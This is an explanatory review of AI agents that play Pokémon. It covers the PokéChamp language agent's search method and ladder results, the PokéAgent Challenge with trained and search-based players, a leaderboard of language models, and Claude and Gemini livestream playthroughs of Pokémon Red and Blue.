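The language model matters too, at least in the main test, where replacing Llama with GPT-4o in the same harness raised the win rate from 56% to 84%. In the other three settings, the gain was only four to seven points. Averaged over all four settings, PokéChamp won 75% with GPT-4o and 64% with Llama. PokéLLMon, which used GPT-4o with a simpler harness, averaged 48%, so changing the harness made a larger difference (27 points) than changing the model (11 points).

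In all four settings, even the version with Llama beat Abyssal more often than the tool did alone, by an average of 24 percentage points. That gain can't all be credited to the language model, because PokéChamp also adds a search and takes suggested switches from Abyssal, while the tool alone has neither. Karten and colleagues did not test the same search with ordinary code proposing the moves and scoring the positions, so their results can't show how much of the improvement comes from looking ahead and how much from the model's knowledge of Pokémon.

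PokéChamp won 76% of its games against PokéLLMon with GPT-4o and 64% with Llama. The paper describes the Llama result as winning consistently, but with 25 games the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 80%, so the two agents could be evenly matched. The Llama version also did better than PokéLLMon against Abyssal in every setting, which is more convincing evidence that it is stronger.

Karten and colleagues call Abyssal the strongest rule-based bot. They did not test PokéChamp against Mariglia's search program, although Grigsby and colleagues rank it among the best Pokémon players of its time. The results show that PokéChamp could beat a decent scripted bot in one popular format. It is uncertain whether it could also do so in eighth-generation random battles with Dynamax, where it won 56%.

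### Predicting moves and winning one-on-one battles

The search depends on the model listing the reply that the opponent will choose. To test how well the model anticipates moves, Karten and colleagues collected more than 3 million Showdown battles, over 500,000 of them from players rated above 1600. They had the model predict the human players' moves from both the mover's side and the opponent's side. The percentages below come from the conference version of the paper.

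| Players' Elo | Own side, first guess | Own side, in top five | Opponent, first guess | Opponent, in top three | Opponent, in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 30% | 58% | 16% | 40% | 53% |
| 1400 | 26% | 43% | 16% | 20% | 39% |
| 1600 | 27% | 53% | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| 1800 | 30% | 66% | 15% | 40% | 53% |

Random guessing would be correct about 7% of the time for the player's own side and less than 1% for the opponent, whose available moves are partly unknown. The model did much better than chance, and its accuracy showed no steady trend with the players' strength.

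A wrong prediction of the player's own move doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice, since several moves may be equally good. Wrong predictions about the opponent are a more serious problem for the search. On 60% to 80% of turns, a search that considered only the model's three most likely replies would leave out the one the human chose. It might still find a good move, because many replies lead to similar positions, but it would often calculate its worst case without the reply it should have prepared for.

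These accuracies are approximate because public recordings show only what a spectator sees, so the researchers had to reconstruct both teams' hidden details before building the prompts. The table also contains an error for players rated 1400. It gives 26% for the first guess and 23% for the first two guesses together, but the second figure can't be lower than the first.

The researchers also tested the agents on 1,000 battles with one creature on each side, drawn from eighth-generation random battles. They kept only battles that Abyssal had won, to ensure that each was winnable. PokéChamp won 86% of them and PokéLLMon won 76%. With samples this large, a ten-point difference is very unlikely to be luck.

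Players cannot switch Pokémon in these battles, so the agent only has to use its four moves in a good order. Karten and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the one-step lookahead. The test is therefore good evidence that the calculator helps, but only weakly supports the model's judgment of complicated positions. Both language agents also lost some battles that the scripted bot won, although damage is random, so even a perfect player would sometimes lose.

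### The ladder rating

Karten and colleagues entered PokéChamp on the public Gen 9 OU ladder from September 1 to 7, 2024. Each player started with 150 seconds for the whole battle and gained up to 15 more per turn. This allows an average of at most about 24 seconds per turn in a 16-turn battle, about the length of PokéChamp's games against bots, and less than 18 in a 60-turn battle.

PokéChamp lost about a third of its games by running out of time. It won 76% of the rest, or about half of all its games. After 50 games, its Elo rating was above 1300. The researchers estimated that without the losses on time, its rating would have been 1300 to 1500, which they equate with the top 30% to 10% of players.

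The upper part of this range is a projection that PokéChamp never reached in play. Karten and colleagues made a stronger claim in a 2024 workshop abstract, which put the agent in the top 10% at an Elo of 1500. They called the rating "projected" in the 2025 paper, but their plain-language summary for the conference says the agent reached it.

A researcher who wants to know how well the agent chooses moves might reasonably exclude its losses on time, since they depend partly on how fast GPT-4o's servers answered in September 2024. Karten and colleagues later gave language agents nearly unlimited time in their benchmark, the PokéAgent Challenge, because they found 60 to 90 seconds per turn too short.

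But removing those games assumes that PokéChamp would have won the same share of them as of the others. Its true win rate would be 51% if it would have lost them all and 84% if it would have won them all. The games it lost on time were probably not typical. PokéChamp plays badly against opponents who stall, and stalling makes battles longer, which leaves less time per turn. Removing these games may therefore remove many that it would have lost anyway. The human opponents also had to play under a time limit.

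The Elo formula gives a rough check on the projection. A 76% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points over the average opponent. Since new accounts start at 1000 and meet players of similar rating, most of PokéChamp's opponents were probably rated below 1300. That suggests a rating below 1500, even excluding losses on time. The win rate is also uncertain because it comes from about 33 finished games. Its interval is 59% to 87%, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly 60 to 330 points.

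The measured rating is also an imprecise guide to the agent's skill. According to Pokémon Showdown, the $K$ factor in its Elo formula is 50 for ratings from 1100 to 1299, so a win over an equal opponent adds 25 points, and four such wins in a row add about 100. Grigsby and colleagues call Showdown's Elo intentionally noisy and recommend the site's other ratings, which Karten and colleagues did not report for PokéChamp. A rating above 1300 after 50 games suggests that the agent was better than the average ladder player, but no measurement puts it in the top tenth.

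On March 3, 2025, the researchers tried a faster version, PokéChamp-Fast, on the ladder. Each turn, the model decides whether to accept the lookahead tool's move or run a shortened minimax search. The agent's rating moved between 1150 and 1310 without settling.

Karten and colleagues attribute the lower rating to changes in the game. Popular teams and strategies had shifted since the model's training data ended, and they suspect that the model relied on its old knowledge even when the prompt contained newer statistics. This is plausible, but the fast version also searched less, and the original rating may have been high by luck. Testing both versions in the same week would have separated these explanations. The fast version is the only one designed to play within the ladder's time limit, and its rating does not support the upper half of the projection.

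### Stalling, repeated switching and informed opponents

Like PokéLLMon, PokéChamp had trouble with opponents who stall, or play for attrition. Karten and colleagues describe a game in which it faced Blissey, a creature with a lot of hit points. PokéChamp correctly sent in Darkrai, whose Focus Blast is strong against Blissey, but then switched to Enamorus, which fainted on arrival from hazards that damage incoming creatures. It brought Darkrai back and used Focus Blast, which missed. It then switched again instead of retrying the move.

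Giving up on Focus Blast after the miss was a mistake, because it was still a good attack. The researchers say such failures happen because the search looks only a few turns ahead, which is too short to show the benefit of keeping up pressure for many turns, and because the score may give too little weight to slow damage from poison and similar effects.

The agent made the opposite mistake against opponents who kept switching. In one game, it repeatedly used Focus Blast while the opponent alternated between two creatures that resist it. The researchers suggest that the agent may find a strong attack against one creature and keep using it after a switch has made it a poor choice. It may also underestimate how often an opponent will switch. A human player would probably have noticed the pattern by the second or third time and chosen an attack that hurt the incoming creature.

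In live demonstrations, players who knew they were facing PokéChamp worked out that it handled switching badly and exploited this weakness. Karten and colleagues conclude that tests should keep the agent anonymous. Anonymity makes sense for measuring play against the usual mix of ladder opponents, but a claim to play at the level of the best humans should be tested against informed opponents. PokéChamp's method of predicting opponents does not change as it plays, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves it open to exploitation.

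### Why a fixed safe move is not enough

Better predictions would help against repeated switching, but the minimax formula itself has a flaw in games where both players choose at once. It assumes that the opponent sees the agent's choice $a$ before picking $b$, which is true in chess but not in Pokémon.

The example of moves X and Y shows the cost. X wins 80% of the time if the opponent stays and 40% if it switches, and Y wins 50% and 70%. The best fixed choice is Y, which guarantees 50%. Now let the agent play X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise. Its chance of winning is

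$$0.8p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.3p \quad\text{if the opponent stays,}$$

$$0.4p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.3p \quad\text{if the opponent switches.}$$

The two are equal at $p = 1/3$, where both give 60%. If the agent plays X at random one time in three, it wins 60% of the time whatever the opponent does, ten percentage points more than the safe move guarantees. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the opponent unless it can also predict the individual choice. The agent can't guarantee more than 60%, because an opponent who stays half the time limits both X and Y to a 60% win rate.

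Karten and colleagues base their formula on the minimax theorem, under which the best guarantee is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first, provided the players can randomize. With fixed moves only, the agent can guarantee 50% if it commits first but gets 70% if the opponent does. The researchers say they restricted PokéChamp to fixed moves because of limits on computation and time. Sampling from a language model makes the agent's choices vary somewhat, but nothing sets the probabilities to make the agent hard to exploit.

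The same assumption can also make an agent too cautious against ordinary opponents. If the opponent in the example switches only 30% of the time, X wins 68% of games and Y wins 56%, but minimax still picks Y. In the bachelor's thesis *Nash equilibrium estimation in competitive Pokémon using search and supervised learning*, van der Heijden objects that minimax avoids a risky move no matter how unlikely the opponent is to punish it. PokéChamp reduces the problem by considering only replies that the model rates as likely, but it ignores how likely each one is.

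Randomizing correctly does not guarantee strong play, though. Van der Heijden built a program that estimates the value of each pair of moves and calculates the equilibrium probabilities. It played against an older minimax program by Mariglia, and both used the same hand-written scoring. It won only 17% of the games with normal competitive teams and 62% with simplified teams. With normal teams and a neural network for scoring, it won 30%. Van der Heijden concludes that inaccurate scoring held the program back. An equilibrium calculated from wrong values can be worse than a cautious move, so PokéChamp might gain more from better scores than from randomizing.

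Mariglia later gave up minimax partly because it had the opponent move second. The current program uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which both sides choose without seeing the other's move. *Stockfish for RBY* says that the usual rule for selecting moves in this kind of search works well in practice, but that even unlimited computation does not make its play hard to exploit. Other selection rules approach an equilibrium, at least once the hidden information has been filled in.

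### Searching from one guessed state

Before searching, PokéChamp estimates the likely true state of the battle, including hidden information, from usage statistics and the turns played so far. It then simulates the next turns from that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the search evaluates moves for a state that differs from the real one.

Ann's choice between three moves, described earlier, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 55% chance that the unseen creature is a Grass type and a 45% chance that it is a Water type. A search that starts from the likelier state assumes Grass and recommends the Fire attack, with an expected win rate of 90%. Ann's real chance with that attack is 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 10% = 54%, while the cautious switch would give her 60%. The search picks the worse move and overestimates her chance of winning by 36 percentage points.

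In Gen 9 OU, where players can see the opposing species, the uncertainty is more often about a statistic or an item. In the earlier damage example, if the most common version of a creature has a defense of 200, a search using that value predicts a knockout, but a creature trained to 300 survives and hits back. Strong players sometimes choose unusual versions for this reason.

Because the search uses a single guess as the opponent's full team, it also ignores the value of information. In the simulated battle, a move gains no extra value by revealing the opponent's item or concealing the agent's own plans. Grigsby and colleagues note that players sometimes try to mislead an opponent about their team and surprise them later, which a search can't plan for if it treats the whole team as known from the start.

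A common remedy is to search from many guesses. Mariglia's program samples several possible versions of the opponent's team, favoring the more likely ones, and runs a search on each. It also rules out versions that contradict what has happened. For example, if a creature takes damage from hazards when it comes in, it can't be holding the boots that protect against them. Mariglia considers predicting the opponent's team at least as important as fast and accurate search.

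Averaging each move's estimated win rate across the searches would solve Ann's problem, since the cautious switch has the best average. But after the switch, the search that assumes Grass plans a Fire attack for the next turn, and the search that assumes Water plans an Electric one. Ann may still not know which is right when that turn comes, so the method overestimates moves that put off a decision. *Stockfish for RBY* describes it as the most reliable of the simple approaches, and describes solving the full hidden-information game exactly as infeasible.

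The remedy would slow PokéChamp down. Mariglia's program evaluates positions with fast ordinary code, so it can run several searches per turn. PokéChamp needs a language model to evaluate each position, so searching from ten guesses instead of one would take about ten times as many calls. With a single guess, it already ran out of time in a third of its ladder games.

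## The PokéAgent Challenge: language agents against trained and search-based players

Hu and colleagues and the PokéChamp team tested their agents mainly against scripted bots and other language agents. In 2025, the PokéAgent Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, put language agents on the same server as much stronger programs that play without a language model. More than 100 teams entered the contest, which had a battling track and a separate race through a single-player Pokémon game. Karten and colleagues report that every top entry in the battling track used reinforcement learning or search, and that none relied on a language model's reasoning.

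The organizers had a stake in both language agents and trained players. They included the developers of PokéChamp, a language agent, and Metamon, a family of players trained by reinforcement learning, and both served as baselines that entrants could build on. Patrick Mariglia, an independent developer, wrote the main search program, Foul Play.

### Metamon: learning from recorded battles

Metamon's networks choose each move from the history of the battle, without searching ahead. Grigsby and colleagues trained them on human battles from Pokémon Showdown, which has kept records for over a decade. These records show battles from a spectator's view, so the researchers, like the PokéChamp team, first had to reconstruct what each player saw.

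The software replays the record and collects everything the battle revealed about each team. It fills the gaps from usage statistics. If a creature never used its fourth move, for example, the software picks one that players often give to that species. It then returns to the first turn and rebuilds what the player would have known at each decision, discarding battles it can't reconstruct reliably. The first version of the data covered 475,000 battles, each from both players' points of view.

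Learning from a fixed collection of past games is called offline reinforcement learning. The simplest approach is to imitate, making the network more likely to choose whatever the human chose, but this copies weak players' mistakes too. Metamon therefore trains a second network, the critic, to estimate $Q(h,a)$, the future reward expected from playing move $a$ after history $h$. If $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the playing network chooses $a$, the advantage of a move is how much better it is than the network's average choice:

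$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid h)\,Q(h,a').$$

Training then minimizes $-w(h,a)\log \pi(a\mid h)$ over the recorded moves, where $w$ controls how strongly the network copies each move. Setting $w = 1$ everywhere gives plain imitation. In one version of Metamon, $w$ is 1 if the advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. Another version gives more weight to moves with larger advantages.

Suppose the critic estimates the network's average chance of winning from some position at 55%. If a human switched creatures there and the critic estimates a 70% chance of winning after the switch, the network learns to switch more often in such positions. If another human attacked and the estimate after the attack is 40%, the first version ignores that example.

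The largest network in the original work is a transformer with 200 million parameters. Language models use the same kind of network, but the leading ones are far larger. Each turn, the network receives 87 words and 48 numbers. Of the opponent's creatures, they describe only the active one, so the network has to remember the others. It learns to guess the opponent's hidden moves or habits without being programmed to, because better guesses win more games.

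Networks trained only on human battles reached a GXE of 41% to 58% against people, depending on the generation. Grigsby and colleagues then added games between their own agents to the training data, which raised GXE to between 64% and 80% and put the best agents in the top 10% of active players in the four oldest generations.

Such games can train a network to play as if its opponents were artificial. The researchers therefore made the games obviously unrealistic, for instance by having a player open with a rarely used creature. When a real battle starts with a normal opening, the network then has no basis for playing as if it faced the opponents from its practice games.

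For the contest, the developers extended Metamon to Gen 9 OU. They released more than 4 million reconstructed human games and 18 million games between programs, along with many of the trained networks.

### Foul Play: searching from many guesses

Foul Play runs Monte Carlo tree search from several guesses of the opponent's team. It uses a scoring function that Mariglia wrote by hand and does not train a network.

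The search repeatedly follows one possible line of play from the current position. At each turn, it has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has hardly tried. A standard rule picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar v_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar v_a$ is the average result of move $a$ so far, $n_a$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose that after 100 visits, one move has averaged 0.60 over 80 tries and another has averaged 0.55 over 20. With $c = 1$, their values are 0.84 and 1.03, so the search tries the second move next.

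Foul Play applies a rule of this kind to each player separately, then draws a random outcome, such as a hit or a miss, according to its probability. When the line reaches a new position, the program scores that position and updates the average scores of the moves that led to it.

In *Foul Play*, Mariglia reports that the search usually follows promising lines of play for ten or more turns, about twice the limit of the earlier minimax version, but poor ones for only two or three. Mariglia told Showdown's players in *(Re-)Introducing Foul Play* that changing the search method was a game changer.

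The guesses about the opponent's team come from a list of possible versions of each species, drawn from usage statistics, published teams and replays. Foul Play shortens the list as the battle reveals information:

- After each attack, the program calculates the damage that different versions would deal or take. In the earlier damage example, a creature that loses 210 hit points can't have a defense of 200, because the attack would have done at least 294.
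- If both players choose moves of equal priority, the faster creature acts first, which sets a minimum or maximum for the opponent's speed.
- Items leave traces too. Rain that lasts more than five turns means that the creature that started it holds an item for extending rain, and a creature that uses a move such as poisoning can't hold an Assault Vest, an item that allows only attacks.

In random battles, a creature often has fewer than a dozen possible versions. Foul Play reached a GXE of 88% in ninth-generation random battles, compared with 80% in Gen 9 OU. Mariglia attributes this kind of difference to better information about the opponent, although the two ladders also have different players.

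### The contest and its results

Karten and colleagues ran the battling track on a separate copy of the Showdown server to avoid interfering with human players. Entrants could compete in Gen 9 OU, Gen 1 OU, or both. Gen 1 OU has fewer creatures and no held items, but players don't see the opposing species before the battle, so more of the relevant information is hidden.

Entrants tested their programs from July to October 2025, playing about 75,000 battles. The organizers then reset the ladder for a two-week qualifying round of 35,000 battles, in which each entrant had one account. In each format, the two entrants with the highest Elo ratings qualified for the finals, and the next six were chosen by Bradley–Terry rating, which required at least 250 battles. These eight played knockout matches, and the first to 50 wins advanced.

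Foul Play beat Q, a trained network, 50–14 in the Gen 9 final. PA-Agent beat 4thLesson 50–28 in the Gen 1 final; both programs build on Metamon. The approximate 95% intervals for the winners' true win rates against these opponents are 67% to 86% for Foul Play and 53% to 74% for PA-Agent, so the stronger program probably won each final. Foul Play's semifinal against PA-Agent was close.

Entrants who extended the organizers' trained baselines took 13 of the 16 places in the two finals. Foul Play took two, after finishing the qualifying round first in Gen 9 but eighth in Gen 1. Porygon2AI, a network that its developers trained independently, took the remaining place. One of the organizers' own networks, Kadabra3, finished first in the Gen 1 qualifying round and second in Gen 9, but was not eligible for a prize.

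PA-Agent's designers first trained on human games, then ran six rounds of battles between their own models, gradually cutting human games from 100% to 10% of the training data. They also tested candidate teams of Pokémon against more than 50 others and kept those that won over 60% of their games. The contest therefore measured team selection as well as skill in battle.

The 13 places make the comparison look more decisive than it was. Metamon was already strong when the organizers released it, so improving it slightly was a more promising way to enter than building a new language agent. The 250-battle minimum also made entry expensive for anyone paying for each reply from a model. Still, entrants could also use PokéChamp and combine it with anything else, and nobody turned it into a top entry. An entrant called August received an award for the best method using only a language model, but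 the judges gave such awards for technical write-ups, regardless of results.

### Ratings against human players

The table shows GXE on Pokémon Showdown's public ladders. The figures for the Metamon networks come from Karten and colleagues, and Foul Play's comes from Mariglia. The human range covers the ten players with the highest Elo ratings in June 2026.

| Player | Gen 1 OU | Gen 9 OU |
|---|---|---|
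| Metamon: Abra (July 2025) | – | 50% |
| Metamon: Kadabra3 (September 2025) | 80% | 64% |
| Metamon: Kakuna (December 2025) | 82% | 71% |
| Foul Play | – | 80% |
| Top ten humans | – | 83–90% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since PokéAgent Challenge's *An Intro to Pokémon AI for Researchers* warns against comparing ratings across formats.

Karten and colleagues call their strongest networks competitive with top human players, which somewhat overstates their strength in Gen 9 OU. If GXE is treated as the chance of beating an average player, the Elo formula implies that a human with a GXE of 88% would win about three in four games against Kakuna and about two in three against Foul Play. Both programs are far above the average ladder player, and Foul Play has been in the top 100, but neither has matched the very best players over many games.

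### Doubles: a win over a professional

Official Pokémon tournaments use a doubles format known as VGC, after the Video Game Championships. Each player has two creatures on the field at once, which allows far more combinations of moves than in one-on-one battles. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained networks for this format by having them imitate human games and then play against themselves.

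The best network from Angliss and colleagues won at least one game against Aaron Traylor, a former regional champion who has competed several times at the World Championships. But both sides used the same team, the only one the network had trained with. The three human testers each played five games in a row and tried to find weaknesses. The network won all five against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player who co-wrote the paper. Strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games, and Angliss and colleagues call the tests anecdotal.

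More systematic tests confirmed that the network was vulnerable. When the researchers trained new networks solely to beat their best ones, the new networks won nearly every game in almost all cases. Training with more teams helped with unfamiliar teams at the expense of familiar ones. A network trained on one team won 70% of games against a version trained on 64 when both used a team they had practiced with, but only 33% when the teams were unfamiliar.

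Angliss and colleagues also included a language agent, Llama 3.1 8B with a basic prompt. It ranked below a program that always chose its most powerful move. They acknowledge that they put little work into the agent, so its rank is not evidence of how well a language agent could play with a good harness.

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a newer doubles program that comes closer to ordinary competition. The program combines a trained network with a search that calculates approximate equilibrium probabilities on each turn. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets on Showdown's ladder against opponents with an average Elo of about 1320, and its GXE was 72% to 74%. In this format, players can see each other's moves, items and abilities, so there is less to guess than in Gen 9 OU.

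Yu found that most of the program's strength came from search. Without it, the network lost even to a simple search that looked one turn ahead and counted material. Yu also replaced the equilibrium calculation with the type of selection rule that Foul Play uses, and the two versions were equally strong against each other. But an opponent that knew the program's strategy and the hidden state won 84% of games against the version with this rule and 50% against the equilibrium version. Foul Play may have a similar weakness that doesn't show up in ordinary ladder games.

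Such tests against people may become harder to run. According to Yu, Showdown began reviewing its policy on bots in December 2025 and introduced technical limits on them in April 2026.

### How the language models ranked

Karten and colleagues also rated 27 language agents on a ladder for Gen 9 OU. Most used the organizers' standard harness, and three small models used PokéChamp's. The table shows ten of the agents, with their average output in tokens per turn and cost per game. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

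| Model | GXE among language agents | Output tokens per turn | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 54 | $0.066 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 4,270 | $1.247 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 76 | $0.020 |
| GLM-5 | 81% | 960 | $0.069 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 115 | $0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 137 | $0.341 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 132 | $0.206 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52% | 6,218 | $0.120 |
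| Kimi K2.5 | 42% | 4,510 | $0.207 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 40% | 8 | $0.014 |

These ratings are relative to a pool that includes models with as few as a billion parameters. Kakuna's 71% comes from games against people, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 91% does not show that it would beat Kakuna.

In the standard harness, ratings depended heavily on the model, ranging from 13% for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. PokéChamp's search helped weak models considerably but left them far behind the best models in the simpler standard harness. Its harness raised Gemma 3 1B from 13% to 42%, Gemma 3 4B from 25% to 47%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 41%. An appendix to the paper gives different figures for Gemma 3 1B, 29% and 53%, but a similar gain.

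The earlier PokéChamp results are out of date as a measure of how well language agents play. PokéChamp with Llama 3.1 8B, which was about even with a scripted bot in Gen 9 OU, has a GXE of 41% on this ladder. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat it in more than nine games out of ten. The newest models on the list date from early 2026, so current ones may be stronger.

Many of the ratings are based on few games. Dividing each model's total cost by its cost per game gives about 130 games for each of the top two models, 45 for Gemini 3 Flash and only 11 for MiniMax M2.5. The rating gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro could easily be due to chance.

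### Time, money and training

The contest's standard rules required faster play than human games do, so that the organizers could collect many results. Karten and colleagues say this lowered the language agents' scores, because agents short of time often fell back on simpler methods or lost by timeout. PokéChamp had the same problem on the human ladder.

The organizers later added a separate ladder with almost unlimited time, where they measured the costs in the table. This removes the time handicap, but the language agents' published ratings compare them only with one another, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap to Metamon or Foul Play came from the time limit. In the same paper, Karten and colleagues still describe the trained agents as far ahead and list closing that gap as an open problem.

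More time also doesn't help every model. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 all wrote thousands of tokens per turn, but GPT-5.2 did very well while the other two ranked in the middle or below. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote only 54 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly few for a reasoning model. The count may leave out hidden reasoning, in which case the real cost per game would be higher.

At the listed prices, the 250 battles needed to qualify would cost about $17 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $312 with GPT-5.2. An entrant comparing several prompts properly would have to pay that repeatedly. A trained network is expensive to produce but cheap to run, so it can play thousands of test games.

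The best argument for language agents is that they need no training on the game. Zhuo and colleagues point out that agents like Metamon need a lot of data and can fail in situations the data doesn't cover. A language agent can try a new format as soon as its harness supports the rules. Metamon's developers needed new data and several rounds of training to raise its Gen 9 GXE from 50% to 71%.

Foul Play weakens this argument, because it doesn't train on the game either. Its strength comes from public statistics, a fast simulator and a hand-written scoring function, which took one developer years of work. Language agents avoid some of that work, but the better ones also depend on damage calculators and usage statistics that other people built. Zhuo and colleagues tested Porimon only against a scripted bot and agents of the PokéLLMon type, so their results don't show whether better prompting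 would let language agents match the strongest programs.

Training can also take less compute than the argument implies. Yu's network required about 250 hours of self-play on a data-center graphics card, plus about 15 hours of training on a faster card.

### Panic and paralysis

Karten and colleagues attribute the language agents' weakness to tasks that need exact calculation, such as estimating probabilities and modeling the opponent. They also describe recurring patterns of bad play, including "panic behavior," in which a weaker model follows a small mistake with a series of worse ones and loses a battle it could still have won. This resembles the panic switching that Hu and colleagues saw in GPT-4, but the term covers any chain of mistakes.

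The other patterns differed between families of models:

- Claude models sometimes accepted a false piece of information and acted on it for a long time.
- Gemini models went back and forth between conflicting goals.
- GPT models kept to a poor plan for too long, sometimes for hours or days. Battles last only about 20 turns, so that observation must come from single-player games.
- Qwen models got stuck in repeated calculations, checking basic type matchups again and again while their time ran out.

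The organizers saw the last pattern when they displayed the models' written reasoning alongside a live battle. On the second turn, Gemma 3 12B wrote briefly that a stronger special attack would help and chose a move to raise it. By the fourth turn, its opponent, Qwen3 14B, had filled its panel with damage calculations and still had not settled on a move.

This shows how a model can lose a battle, but not how much the habit hurts its results overall. Qwen3 14B, the model that hesitated, had a higher GXE on the language-agent ladder than Gemma 3 12B (43% versus 37%). To measure the effect, researchers would have to count how often each pattern occurs and compare the results of games with and without it.

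### Battling skill and standard benchmarks

If battling drew on the same abilities as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, ordinary benchmark scores should predict which models play well. Karten and colleagues tested this using BenchPress, a table of 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks. The scores are so redundant that two underlying factors account for about 91% of the variation, and five benchmarks predict the other 44 to within about seven points.

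Among the 16 models with battling scores, the same two factors explained only 27% of the variation in GXE. The researchers also compared the ranking of models by GXE with their ranking on each benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average size of the correlation was 0.45, and the highest for any benchmark was 0.77. Karten and colleagues conclude that battling is nearly orthogonal to standard benchmarks, meaning it measures something almost unrelated to what they measure.

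That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. An average of 0.45 is a moderate relationship, and many researchers would call 0.77 a strong one. With only 16 models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about zero to nearly 0.8. The highest of 49 correlations is also probably partly luck.

Some ratings are based on a few dozen games or fewer, which adds noise and makes any correlation look weaker. The results suggest that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how a particular model will play. Better general models may still tend to be better at Pokémon, as the broad order of the language-agent ladder suggests, with leading models at the top and very small ones at the bottom.

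## Single-player Pokémon: how much the surrounding software contributes

The commercial Pokémon games are mainly single-player adventures. The player walks through a fictional region, catches and trains creatures, and beats eight gym leaders and then a champion. Since 2025, developers have had language models play these games on public livestreams. The software around the model, called the harness, differs widely between runs and has changed often, so these runs are useful for studying how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the harness.

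### A long game without a rival player

The computer controls every opponent in the adventure, so the agent doesn't have to outguess a human who is also trying to predict its moves. The main hidden information is the map, because the screen shows only the player's immediate surroundings and the player has to walk through a cave or building to see the rest of it.

Most single steps are easy, but a playthrough takes thousands of them, and many depend on earlier ones. *The Environment*, part of the documentation of a project to train an agent on Pokémon Red, charts the required objectives. For example, before facing the gym leader Blaine, the player must obtain a flute, use it on Snorlax, a sleeping creature, get the Surf move from the Safari Zone and find a key in a mansion. To cross Victory Road, the last cave, the player needs the Strength move, which an old man trades for gold teeth that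 are also in the Safari Zone.

An agent that overlooks one item may have to come back for it much later. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a LessWrong post that follows Anthropic's models through Pokémon Red, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 left the Safari Zone with Surf but without the Gold Teeth. The model had to return later, though its stored notes helped it find the place quickly. Other mistakes are harder to trace. *ASH* (2026) points out that the choice of a first creature may decide a battle dozens of hours later.

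### The public runs of 2025

David Hershey of Anthropic created Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 35,000 actions on a small part of Pokémon Red. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes two of its failures. After one defeat, the game returned the player to a Pokémon Center near a cave, and the model wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave. Another promising run ended because the model did not realize it had to talk to a character named Bill.

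Google's and OpenAI's models finished the game that year. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, a near-twin of Red, in about 406 hours, and GPT-5 completed Red in 6,470 steps. Outside developers built both harnesses. Karten and colleagues compared the three systems as they were in mid-2025:

| Run | What the model received | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Screenshot, location, walkable squares, team | Route finder | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
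| GPT | Screenshot, location, team, money, colors of squares | Buttons, a small map the model built itself | Goal list, notepad |
| Gemini | Screenshot, positions of objects, properties of squares | Route-finding agent, running code, tools the model wrote | Notepad, markers on a map |

Gemini's harness also had a tool just for the puzzles in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. According to the Gemini 2.5 technical report, quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the tool prompted Gemini to solve these puzzles by simulating the moves mentally. Gemini did the reasoning, but the developer had worked out that it would need a specialized tool for them.

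The results can't be ranked because the models played different games and the projects had no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn. Total hours aren't comparable either. All three harnesses froze the game while waiting for the model's response, so the total depends partly on how fast a company's servers replied. Even with one model and one game, results depend heavily on the tools. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, also stresses this.

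### Smaller harnesses in 2026

Karten and colleagues report that leading models had also finished the later games Crystal and Emerald by early 2026. Claude took longer to finish Red because Hershey's harness gave it less help than Gemini got.

Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in Silph Co., an office building where the player needs to pick up a key card from the floor. It spent just over 50,000 steps there, mostly because it treated the card as irrelevant. The whole game up to that point had taken 29,000 steps. A mansion later took another 112,000. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months because it did not find the switches.

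Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it two new tools, one to zoom in on part of the screen and one to save screenshots. But the model could see the switches without zooming, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* credits the win mainly to better vision, along with many small improvements. The harness also no longer had some of its earlier aids, including a second copy of Claude that reviewed the first one's play.

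Viewers who commented on the post were less sure that vision had been the obstacle. One recalled that Opus 4.6 could see the switches but took them for floor decoration, which is a mistake in reasoning. Another pointed out that Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses per step, so its lower step count doesn't show that it played more efficiently. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away an item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier versions had lost progress by using Dig to leave caves when they got confused. Nobody ran the old models in the new harness, so it is uncertain how much each change helped.

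About two months earlier, Gemini had finished Blue with a harness roughly as limited as Claude's. The harness's developer had removed the map, the boulder helper and the ready-made route finder, though Gemini could still write its own route-finding code. The elaborate harness of 2025 was therefore no longer necessary to finish the game.

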